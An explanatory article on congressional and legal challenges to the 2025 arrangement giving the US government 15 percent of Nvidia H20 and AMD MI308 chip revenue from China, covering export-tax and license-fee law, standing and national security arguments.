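# Congressional challenges to the 15 percent revenue share on Nvidia and AMD chip sales to China

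## What was announced in August 2025 and what was paid

In August 2025 President Donald Trump said the US government would take 15 percent of the revenue that the American companies Nvidia and AMD earned from selling certain artificial intelligence (AI) chips in China. In return, the companies would get the export licenses they needed to make the sales. The United States had limited exports of advanced chips to China for several years, out of concern that they would strengthen China's military and AI industry. Fortune (2025) called the exchange of licenses for a share of revenue unprecedented.

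Members of Congress from both parties objected within days. They doubted that the government could lawfully charge for a license, and they disliked putting a price on a national security control. The dispute continued after Trump approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, in December 2025, this time for a 25 percent share. In December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel testified that the company had never paid the original 15 percent.

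### Export licenses and the two chips

An export license is government permission to send a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licenses for products with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The exporter files an application that describes the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments and then approves the sale, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as limits on who may use the product. The 15 percent share immediately raised legal problems because ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with an application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

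Whether an AI chip needs an export license depends largely on technical thresholds. In its report for the quarter that ended on July 27, 2025, Nvidia listed the measures that matter for China: a chip's total processing performance, its "performance density" (roughly, performance relative to chip size), and how fast it exchanges data with memory and other chips. Such thresholds give companies a reason to design products that fall just below them, such as Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Both are less capable than their makers' best chips. AMD built the MI308 to meet the earlier American limits on exports to China, according to Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race*, and for a time those limits allowed the sales.

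### From the April license requirement to the August announcement

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308. Neither company had a license, so the requirement was in effect a ban. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20 stock and supplies it had committed to buy, and its H20 revenue fell by $4.0 billion from one quarter to the next. AMD put its inventory and related charges at about $800 million.

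In July the administration reversed course and became open to granting licenses, but it did not immediately grant any. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said the government began its license review in late July. AMD was still waiting when it published its results on August 5, and it declined to predict any MI308 sales in China, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that approvals could take "a few quarters."

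Five days later, on August 10, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in Bloomberg that both companies had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China as part of a deal to secure the licenses. They cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

Trump confirmed the arrangement on August 11. He told reporters at the White House that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15. Trump said the company owed the country something because he was giving it "a release." He openly described the money as a price for permission, rather than a fee to cover the cost of reviewing licenses or a tax that Congress had authorized, which later made the arrangement harder to defend.

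Huang has also described negotiating a percentage with Trump for a different chip, the H200. According to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026), Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent, that he had suggested 15, and that he had accepted Trump's decision on 25. The two accounts are easy to confuse because both include the 15 percent figure.

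### Terms that the administration left open

The companies' disclosures to investors give the most exact public description of the 15 percent share. Both companies described it as 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales, of the H20 for Nvidia and the MI308 for AMD. The government would therefore receive $1,500 on a chip that sold for $10,000, regardless of what the chip cost to make.

Almost everything else about the mechanism stayed vague. After Trump announced the charge, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in August that the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. Six Senate Democrats wrote to Trump to ask what legal standards his officials had applied, how they would calculate and collect the 15 percent, and what they would do with the money. The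 administration never publicly settled these questions. It published no regulation or contract that bound the companies to pay, named no office to receive the payments, and gave no purpose for the revenue more specific than benefiting the country.

Senior officials nonetheless talked about repeating the arrangement. Leavitt called the deal "a creative idea and solution" and said that it might expand to other companies. By late August, Fortune reported, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were presenting it as a model for firms that hoped to sell sensitive technology to China. This explains some of the alarm in Congress. The sums were small relative to the federal budget, but officials could extend the method from two chips to many other controlled products.

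The objectors included several people with a direct say over export controls or trade. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the China Select Committee). He had already objected in a July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Axios reported, before the 15 percent share became public. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was then the committee's ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls in the Senate, and Gregory Meeks of New York is the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles them in the House. Linda Sánchez of California is the ranking member of the House Ways and Means subcommittee on trade.

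### What Nvidia and AMD told their investors

Press reports in August 2025 treated the payment as agreed. The companies were more careful in writing to investors, to whom they can be liable for misleading statements.

On August 27 Nvidia's Kress said that some customers in China had received licenses in the preceding weeks, but that the company had shipped no H20s under them. She said American officials had "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue, but that the government had published no regulation to that effect. Nvidia repeated the point in its quarterly report and warned that any request for a percentage of revenue might expose it to litigation, raise its costs, and help competitors that faced no such demand. Nvidia did not write in these passages that it had agreed to pay. A company that considered itself bound to pay 15 percent of a product's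 revenue would ordinarily call the payment an obligation rather than an expectation.

There was also very little revenue to share. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended July 27. It sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China, but the 15 percent share did not cover that sale. Kress told investors that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, which would have put the U.S. government's share at $300 million to $750 million. Nvidia left these potential sales out of its forecast. One obstacle was that the Chinese government had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia wrote had discouraged customers from buying.

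In its report for the quarter that ended on September 27, 2025, AMD wrote that it had obtained some licenses but had recorded no MI308 revenue from customers in China. Like Nvidia, it mentioned the expectation of a 15 percent share and the lack of a regulation, and it gave a similar warning about litigation. Su was more accommodating in early December, when she said publicly that AMD was prepared to pay the 15 percent if it shipped the chips (BNN Bloomberg, *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax*, 2025).

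AMD began shipping MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025 and reported about $390 million in revenue from those sales for the quarter. Fifteen percent of that would be about $58 million. According to TrendForce's *AMD 1Q Sales to Slip Despite $100M MI308 China Boost* (2026), the company expected about $100 million more in the first quarter of 2026, which would have added about $15 million. Yet in its February 2026 annual report, AMD still described the 15 percent as an expectation officials had expressed in August 2025, and wrote that the government had not published a regulation establishing it.

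### Teter's testimony

Nvidia's account became public sixteen months after the announcement, almost incidentally, through an investigation by the China Select Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee into the company's compliance with export controls and its dealings with the administration. The committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2, 2026. He testified under oath and behind closed doors before the chairmen and ranking members of both committees, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). The two chairmen published the transcript on December 7.

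Teter said the administration had expressed "an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay the 15 percent on H20 sales. He had replied that the company would not, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." Gooding's *Newsweek* article, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, quotes him citing both prohibitions that members of Congress had raised in 2025, ECRA's on license fees and the Constitution's on export taxes. Teter said Nvidia did eventually ship some H20s, "which wasn't very much," but "we didn't pay any 15 percent" on them.

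Teter also described part of how the White House arrived at its numbers. He said Trump had been "casting around," asking what would happen to Nvidia's business if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent, and Huang's role was to explain the commercial consequences. Trump later chose 25 percent for the H200, so Teter may have been describing either round of bargaining or both. In either case, his account suggests that Trump was looking for a fee that the trade could bear. Nothing in it suggests that anyone estimated what the licenses cost to administer or what harm the exports might do.

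In August 2025, Lowenkron and Sasso relied on a single anonymous source to report that both companies had agreed to pay the revenue share. Trump then said that he had struck a deal, and Nvidia did not publicly contradict him. It is quite possible that Huang agreed on a figure with the president and that Nvidia's lawyers later declined to pay it without a legal instrument. Huang's evidence about the H200 makes this more plausible, since he readily said that he had accepted the president's rate for that chip. If so, the 2025 reports were right that the two men had made a bargain but wrong, or at least premature, in treating it as a commitment by the company.

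The claim that Nvidia paid nothing on the H20 looks solid, even though Teter, as general counsel, has every reason to show that the company avoided a payment he believes the law forbids. He was under oath on a point that the government's accounts could disprove, and his version matches what Nvidia wrote in August 2025, when it faced no investigation of this kind. In Nvidia's case, then, the members of Congress who called the 15 percent share unlawful were objecting to a payment that the government had demanded but never collected.

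AMD's case is less clear, and more money was at stake. AMD had hundreds of millions of dollars in MI308 sales to which the 15 percent would have applied, and its chief executive had said she was ready to pay. In discussing the MI308, AMD's annual report mentions the government's expectation, the missing regulation and the risk of litigation, but no payment. This omission is weak evidence that AMD did not pay, because a company warning of a possible request for money would have good reason to mention that it had already paid some. It is much weaker evidence than Teter's flat denial, and Teter could speak only for Nvidia. It remains unknown whether AMD ever sent the government any of the roughly $58 million implied by its sales in late 2025.

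## Whether the payment was an unlawful export tax or license fee

Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, made the fullest congressional case that the 15 percent share was illegal. On September 11, 2025, a month after Trump announced the share, Linda Sánchez and 14 colleagues wrote to ask him to reverse the arrangement and explain its legal basis (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

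The members argued that the payment was both a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids, and a fee for a license, which ECRA forbids. The Constitution's Export Clause bars any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State," and ECRA bars BIS from charging for anything "in connection with" the handling of a license application. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that Congress could amend ECRA to allow such fees but cannot authorize a charge that the Export Clause forbids.

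The administration offered little legal argument in reply. Leavitt deferred to the Commerce Department on the legal question, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported, and other officials defended the sales as good policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" in July and said that the United States gained when Chinese firms kept using American technology, according to BNN Bloomberg. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the deal could make Nvidia's chips "the bellwether for Chinese technology" while taxpayers received a share, Export Compliance Daily reported. These are reasons to allow the exports, but they give no legal basis for charging for them. The better defenses come from outside lawyers and analysts, some of whom disliked the deal.

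### A tax or an agreed price

The simplest defense of the payment is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to it. Governments do not usually negotiate a tax rate with a single taxpayer, but Trump negotiated this rate. BNN Bloomberg reported that trade lawyer Jeremy Iloulian found it hard to tell whether the payment was an "export tax" or something else. The Tax Policy Center thought the administration was inclined to present the government as a sort of business partner to the companies, which would make the payment a share of revenue rather than a tax.

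A business partner normally contributes something, such as money or work, but here the government contributed only its permission. On the Tax Notes podcast episode *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports*, contributing editor Joseph Thorndike said the companies could either pay the 15 percent or lose the sale, which he called "not very voluntary." His colleague Robert Goulder compared the payment to a retail sales tax, which people can avoid only by not buying. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has studied the Export Clause, told Fortune that he did not see what the payment could be other than a tax.

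Eric Talley of Columbia Law School objected in the same article that the government already has broad authority to ban exports on national security grounds, and that a ban is economically equivalent to an infinitely high tax. A 15 percent levy is therefore less extreme than what the government may already do, though Talley still thought the arrangement had "the smell of a governmental shakedown." He is right about the economics, but the Constitution treats bans and taxes differently. It lets Congress regulate foreign commerce, which can include stopping it, and separately denies Congress the power to tax exports. Calling the levy a mild form of regulation would not exempt it either. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Constitutional Convention had voted down a proposal to limit the clause to taxes "for the purpose of revenue."

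Nvidia later shipped H20s without paying, which gives the defense that the payment was an agreed price some support it lacked in 2025. The government evidently did not enforce payment as a condition of those shipments, and a demand that a company can safely ignore looks less like a tax. This helps the defense only if the payment was optional, however, and Trump had presented it as the price of the licenses.

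Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, gave another reason the constitutional claim might fail in Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025). He read the Export Clause as a limit on Congress, which had not imposed this charge. The Supreme Court has also described the clause as a restriction on Congress. But the president has no taxing power of his own, so if the payment was a tax that Congress never approved, it was unlawful whether or not the clause applied. Packard acknowledged this separation-of-powers problem but set it aside. The lawyer Vivian Dong made it central to her argument in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). She cited *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that recover the cost of a specific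 service from charges that raise revenue as taxes do.

### The user fee exception

The government may charge exporters for services it provides them. The leading case is *Pace v. Burgess*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in the 1870s. Congress had taxed manufactured tobacco at up to 32 cents a pound but exempted tobacco meant for export. To stop manufacturers from falsely claiming the exemption, Congress required a stamp on each export package, which cost 25 cents at first and later 10 cents. A manufacturer in Richmond, Virginia, sued to recover what he had paid for the stamps.

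The Court upheld the charge. The stamp cost the same regardless of how much tobacco the package held or what it was worth, and the price was reasonable given the cost of policing the exemption. The justices regarded the charge as payment for a service that spared the exporter a tax. They also warned against "the imposition of a duty under the pretext of fixing a fee."

More than a century later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the government tried to fit a percentage charge into this exception. U.S. Shoe sought a refund of a harbor maintenance charge it had paid on exports, set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. The government called the charge a user fee, and it had a respectable argument, since the money went into a fund for harbors. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the company. It reasoned that a ship's need for harbor services depends on factors such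 as its size and how long it stays in port, and that the value of its cargo is a poor guide to that need. The Court held that a valid fee must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service.

The 15 percent share fits the exception much less well than the harbor charge did. If Nvidia sold $1 billion of H20s in China, the government's share would be $150 million, while the harbor charge on the same value would have been $1.25 million. If Nvidia then doubled its price and sold the same number of chips to the same buyers, the share would rise to $300 million, but the cost of BIS's license review would not rise because the chip, customers and intended uses would be the same.

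The planned use of the money also did not fit a user fee. Fortune reported that Bessent said it would go to paying down the national debt. The harbor charge at least paid for harbors. Jensen could not see how the chip payment could qualify as a user fee, and Thorndike thought it "a very hard case to make."

The user fee exception should not cover a charge for permission to export. If it did, the government could turn any export tax into a user fee by first requiring a license, and the Export Clause would prohibit almost nothing. The payment could be defended on the ground that the exception covers government "benefits" as well as services, and that access to the Chinese market is a benefit worth more to a company that sells more, but that benefit is just permission to export.

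### Whether the charge fell on exporting

A tax violates the Export Clause only if it falls on exports. Exporters still pay ordinary taxes, such as those on property and profits. The Supreme Court has had to decide how closely a tax must be tied to exporting before the clause forbids it.

*Fairbank* involved a ten-cent stamp tax on export bills of lading, the documents that record goods accepted for shipment. A court had fined a railroad agent $25 for issuing one without the stamp, for wheat going from Minnesota to Liverpool. The government argued that it was taxing the document, not the wheat. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because exporters needed the document, so taxing it burdened exports just as taxing the goods would. The Court also reasoned that the small amount made no difference, because if Congress could charge ten cents, it could charge any sum.

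The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to insurance in *Thames & Mersey Ins. Co. v. United States* (1915). An insurer had paid a stamp tax on policies that covered exports at sea. The Court asked whether the tax was "so directly and closely related" to the process of exporting that it was in substance a tax on exporting. In practice, exporters usually had to present an insurance policy with the bill of lading to get paid, so the Court held that insurance was an integral part of exporting and the tax was invalid.

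Packard relied on *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), a U.S. Supreme Court case that the exporter lost. Peck bought goods in the United States and sold them abroad. In 1914 it earned about $30,000 in net income from exporting and about $12,000 from other sources, and paid the ordinary corporate income tax on the total. It argued that taxing its export income violated the clause. The Court upheld the tax because it applied to net income from all sources, did not single out exports, and came due only after the company had completed its sales and covered its expenses and losses.

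*Peck* only weakly supports the 15 percent share, which resembled the tax in that case mainly because both were due after a sale. The share applied to revenue rather than profit, so Nvidia would have owed $150 million on $1 billion of sales even if it had lost money on every chip. It also applied to two companies' sales of particular chips to one country, and only because they were exporting them there. In the same opinion, the Court listed "the act or occupation of exporting" among the things the clause protects from taxation, which fits a charge for permission to export fairly well.

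A closer precedent is *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), in which the Court held that a general sales tax could not apply to baseball equipment sold for export. The sale took place as the goods began their journey abroad, so a tax on the sale was a tax on the export. The Court recounted this case in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), its next major decision on the clause after some seventy years. IBM had shipped products to its foreign subsidiaries, and the Internal Revenue Service taxed the premiums for insuring those shipments with foreign companies. The government asked the Court to overrule *Thames & Mersey* and allow taxes that treated exports and other goods alike. The Court refused, holding that even a nondiscriminatory tax may not fall on goods in export transit. The 15 percent share would have been harder to defend than the insurance tax because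 the share applied only to exports.

### Chips shipped from Taiwan

All of these cases involved goods that left the United States, whereas the H20 and MI308 mostly did not. Nvidia and AMD design their chips but pay the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them, and Reason reported that TSMC made these two primarily in Taiwan and secondarily in Nanjing, China. Packard pointed out that the companies might therefore not be exporting them from the United States. An H20 that goes straight from Taiwan to a buyer in Shanghai is not obviously an article "exported from any State."

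The most serious weakness in the constitutional claim is that the Export Clause may not cover chips made abroad, which Sánchez and her colleagues did not address. They cited *IBM* to argue that the clause categorically bars export taxes. But IBM had made its products in the United States, and the case did not settle whether the clause covers an American company's sale of foreign-made goods. Dong considered the arrangement illegal on several grounds, but wrote only that the payment "may" violate the Export Clause. She acknowledged that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods shipped from American soil, and that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the question. Her argument was stronger for the later H200 sales, because the government required those chips to pass through the United States.

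The natural reading of the export clause favors the administration when the chips never enter the country. The framers wanted to protect the states' own exports, particularly Southern crops, from a national government that might tax them heavily. Taxing chips that never enter the country has little to do with that concern. If the clause does not cover such chips, Congress could probably tax their sale by American companies, but it had not done so, and Dong's separation-of-powers objection would still apply. The members who wrote to Trump would have had a stronger constitutional argument if they had relied on Congress's exclusive power to tax rather than on the ban on export taxes alone.

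### The statutory ban on license fees

The place of manufacture matters much less under ECRA. The statute covers re-exports between foreign countries as well as exports from the United States, including foreign-made products with enough American content. The companies needed BIS licenses wherever TSMC made the chips, and the fee ban applies to applications for those licenses. The Cato Institute therefore thought the statutory objection would survive for chips shipped from abroad, although the constitutional objection would be weaker. Quartz reported that Peter Harrell, a trade official in the Biden administration, also pointed to the ban, which Trump had signed into law in 2018.

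The ECRA ban applies only if the payment is a "fee," and the administration could say that it was not. But the government would invite that ban if it called the payment a fee to avoid the Export Clause. Calling it a tax to avoid ECRA would require authority from Congress. The most consistent position would be that the companies volunteered the money, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's own account of asking for 20 percent in return for licenses.

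A better defense is that the ban on fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application may cover only administrative charges, such as a filing fee or an hourly rate for the official who reviews the paperwork. On that reading, the 15 percent share falls outside the ban because it came due only after BIS had approved the license and the company had sold the chips, so a licensed company that made no sales would owe nothing.

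The broader reading seems better. Congress banned fees "in connection with" processing an application, a looser phrase than "for." The Congressional Research Service thought this wording arguably bars the government even from using a different statute to impose a charge related to an ECRA license. It was writing about the 25 percent charge on the H200, but the point applies more easily to the 15 percent share, which had no other statute behind it. The later due date does little to support the narrow reading, because an official who offers to approve an application in return for a share of future sales has set the charge while considering the application, even though he collects it afterward. The narrow reading would also have the odd result of letting BIS demand $150 million for approving an application while barring it from charging $50 to open the file.

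Goulder, however, called the statutory position "a little bit of a mixed record" because he believed that other rules let the Treasury collect fees for granting export licenses, though he did not identify them. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no court decision interpreting the fee ban.

A challenger would have to do more than show that the broad reading of the fee ban is the better one, because ECRA exempts BIS from the law usually used to challenge agency decisions. Dong argued that a court could still step in where an agency plainly exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory." She thought the fee ban met this test and distinguished it from two earlier challenges to BIS in which the plaintiffs could not point to a specific command. She is probably right, but the government would only need to show that "in connection with"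 is unclear enough for BIS not to have plainly violated the ban, not that the phrase has a narrow meaning.

The claim based on the fee ban is the stronger of the two in the Sánchez letter. It does not depend on where the chips were shipped from, and the main argument against it requires a strained reading of a short sentence.

### Why nobody sued

A federal court can rule on whether a policy is lawful only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the policy caused and that a court could remedy. Export Clause cases have usually come from companies that paid a charge and sued to get it back, as IBM and U.S. Shoe did. By the time the Supreme Court heard *U.S. Shoe*, some 4,000 similar cases were pending in the trade court.

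Nvidia and AMD had strong reason not to sue as U.S. Shoe did. U.S. Shoe could win its refund and keep exporting shoes, but a chip company that defeated the 15 percent share would still need a license, and the government could refuse to grant one in response. As Goulder noted, the companies were better off selling chips and giving up 15 percent than selling none. Nvidia then chose not to pay, so it had no money to recover. If AMD did pay, it could have sued for a refund, but it would have faced the same risk to its licenses.

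Other plaintiffs would have had more trouble. Jensen asked in August 2025 who, "if anyone," would have standing. Goulder suggested that a shareholder might claim lost profits, but the company could answer that the deal had increased its profits by reopening the Chinese market. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware over the later 25 percent arrangement, citing ECRA's fee ban, but they sought access to company records rather than an order ending the payments.

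Goulder and Dong both thought that states such as California might sue over lost tax revenue. Dong explained that a state typically calculates a company's tax by multiplying its tax rate by the company's net income and by the share of the company's sales made in the state. If a state has a 9 percent tax rate and accounts for a tenth of a company's sales, a deductible payment of $150 million to the federal government would cost the state $1.35 million. This loss would be a real injury to the state, but only if the company made the payment.

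Dong was much more optimistic than Jensen about finding a plaintiff. Her candidates included Chinese chipmakers that would face new competition, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers whose Chinese rivals would get better hardware, and customers who might wait longer for their own chips. Their injuries would come from the licenses rather than the payment. Dong linked the two by citing Trump's statements, which suggested he would not have allowed the exports without the money. If so, a court that struck down the payment would also remove the reason for the licenses.

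Her argument was reasonable when she made it in January 2026, but Teter's testimony has badly weakened it for the H20. If Nvidia shipped H20s without paying, a competitor would struggle to show that the payment caused the licenses to be granted or that a ruling against the payment would stop the sales. The Congressional Research Service had already said that if nobody with standing sued over the H200 charge, Congress's response might decide, in practice, whether the executive branch could make such arrangements.

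## Whether a security control may be traded for revenue

Many of the members who opposed the payment would have objected even if it were lawful. They argued that the chips would strengthen China's AI industry and military, that a share of the revenue would give the government a reason to approve risky licenses, and that companies, allies and China would stop respecting a control that the government would waive for money. Members often made these arguments together, but a person can accept one and reject the others. NOTUS's *Critics of Trump's Chip Deal Say It's Undercutting His Efforts* reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, supported licenses for both companies and objected only to linking the licenses to revenue.

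### What the H20 would add to Chinese AI

Moolenaar made the most detailed case against the chips themselves on July 18, 2025, about three weeks before the 15 percent share became public. In a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in high-bandwidth memory. This memory feeds data to the processor quickly, which matters a great deal for inference, or running a trained model to answer users. A chip can therefore run models well even if its raw processing power falls well short of Nvidia's best.

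Moolenaar gave two examples, both from commercial AI. His committee had concluded in April that H20s directly enabled the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop its R1 reasoning model. Tencent had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, and Moolenaar thought this almost certainly took a cluster equivalent to more than 4,550 of them, which would count as a supercomputer under American export rules. For the military risk, he instead asked the Commerce Department to estimate how much China's armed forces would gain if someone diverted H20s from an approved buyer.

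Six Democratic senators, including Warren, warned Trump in an August 15 letter that advanced AI chips could improve China's hypersonic weapons, communications, surveillance and battlefield decisions, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (2025). An Nvidia spokesperson denied this, telling The Hill that the H20 "would not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that selling it would have won over developers worldwide.

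The administration responded that the chip was old. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had it in a different form, according to Ruwitch's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). Bessent placed it "four, five, six levels down the chip stack" and said there were no national security concerns, according to Zafar's *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA's 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax*.

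Moolenaar had already argued in July that the H20 should instead be compared with the chips that China could get at home in large numbers. He cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips. He proposed that the Commerce Department set its limit slightly above current Chinese capability and raise it as Chinese chips improved. Tom's Hardware noted that American companies could still compete with Chinese chipmakers under such a rule, without giving Chinese buyers anything they could not develop with domestic chips.

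Moolenaar was right that the H20 was better than China's own chips, and Lutnick had more or less conceded it. Quartz reported that Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead" of what China could make so that Chinese customers would keep buying American chips, which makes sense only if the H20 was better. Nvidia's denial is also hard to accept as worded, because a general-purpose chip good enough to attract the world's developers can do military work too. But Moolenaar's focus on scale fits commercial AI better than military AI. An army that needs a few thousand chips could probably get them from Huawei's 200,000, so withholding the H20 would hold back China's AI companies more surely than its armed forces.

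White House spokesperson Kush Desai complained instead that Democrats had said nothing when the Biden administration allowed H20 sales to China. That may be a fair criticism of some Democrats, but Trump's own administration had stopped the sales in April on security grounds, and the deal's critics included Moolenaar, a Republican.

The argument over Huawei resumed in December 2025, when Trump approved H200 sales to China. News reports said White House officials had found that a Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Moolenaar replied in another letter on December 12 that Huawei had managed this only by using more than five times as many chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He considered a country's total computing power the decisive measure. Linking more chips together makes one system faster but leaves fewer chips for other systems.

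Moolenaar also doubted that Huawei could make enough of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C. The research firm TechInsights had found critical parts from TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in the chip, and TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. Moolenaar took this as proof that China could not produce such chips at scale on its own. The findings are good evidence of that, but they also mean that China's supply was never limited to what its own factories could make.

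### Keeping China on American chips

The administration made a better argument when it accepted that China wanted the chips. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said it would be a mistake to "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market" when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a less capable chip, Wccftech reported. Lutnick hoped Chinese developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack," meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Switching to Huawei's chips is harder for developers who have written their programs for Nvidia's, so a sale today makes another more likely. Bessent also worried about other countries, where he did not want Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road," a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad.

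This plan needs large sales to work. A few thousand H20s would add little to China's computing power, but they would keep few developers on American technology. Creating more dependence would require more sales, which would give China more of the computing power Moolenaar fears.

The 15 percent share also worked against the plan. To keep $10,000 from each chip after paying the government, Nvidia would have to charge about $11,765, almost 18 percent more. It could hold its price and accept a lower profit, but then it would have less reason to compete for Chinese customers. Either way, the charge would act like a tariff in Huawei's favor. The effect would probably have been modest, and it never arose for the H20 because Nvidia did not pay. Beijing did much more than the charge to limit sales.

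By mid-August 2025, Chinese regulators had moved from questioning the H20's security to discouraging purchases. In a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025), Bernstein analyst Qingyuan Lin described hearing of a "hard mandate" and of officials stopping additional H20 orders at some companies. The report also cited The Information's account that regulators had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases until a security review was complete. According to OODA Loop, the Financial Times reported that Beijing's campaign intensified after Lutnick's "addicted" remark, which some senior Chinese leaders found "insulting."

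Bessent took these warnings as a sign that Beijing feared Nvidia's chips would become the standard in China. If he was right, Beijing understood the plan and had good reason to block it. In December, Sacks himself said of the H200 that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" in favor of domestic ones, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). At a House hearing the next month, Matt Pottinger, a senior Asia adviser in Trump's first term, called the idea that American sales would discourage Chinese competitors a "fantasy," according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Beijing's resistance was not complete, since AMD sold MI308s in China in late 2025.

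Chinese companies still needed more chips than China could make. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. His testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), drew on estimates from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips and American output at about 6.89 million. Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) that the Ascend 910C had sold out by August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. In September, Huawei brought its next training chip forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward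 again* (2026).

This shortage supports Moolenaar's argument. If Chinese buyers take every chip that Huawei can make, an imported H20 mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Nvidia would also take few sales from Huawei in the short run, although taking sales from Huawei was the point of Sacks's plan.

Sacks had a stronger case about the longer run. Deng reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon were on course to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that Huawei was exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. Sacks had warned of roughly this, but it happened after the administration had reopened sales, so export licenses were evidently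 not enough to prevent it. The administration could not make Beijing accept dependence on American chips by offering them. Feith and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* both pointed out that China already had a policy of technological self-reliance.

### A reason to approve risky licenses

In August 2025, Moolenaar said the United States should not "set a precedent that incentivizes the Government to grant licenses" for technology that would improve China's AI, according to Axios. An official reviewing a license should ask what the buyer could do with the product. Once the government takes a share of the revenue, refusing a license costs it money, and it loses the most on the products China wants most. The senators' August 15 letter compared the payment to "a commission on a sale."

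Trump gave this objection some support on the day he confirmed the deal. He suggested he might also allow sales of a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's much more advanced line of chips, for 30 to 50 percent of the revenue, compared with 15 percent for the H20. Someone concerned mainly with security would become more reluctant to allow sales as the chips became more powerful, rather than ask for a larger share of the revenue.

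Bessent thought the arrangement could spread to other industries now that the government had tried it on two companies. "Why not expand it?" he asked, according to Lichtenberg's *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a 'model'* (2025). But his assurance that there was no security concern applied to the H20, and he could not give it in advance for later products.

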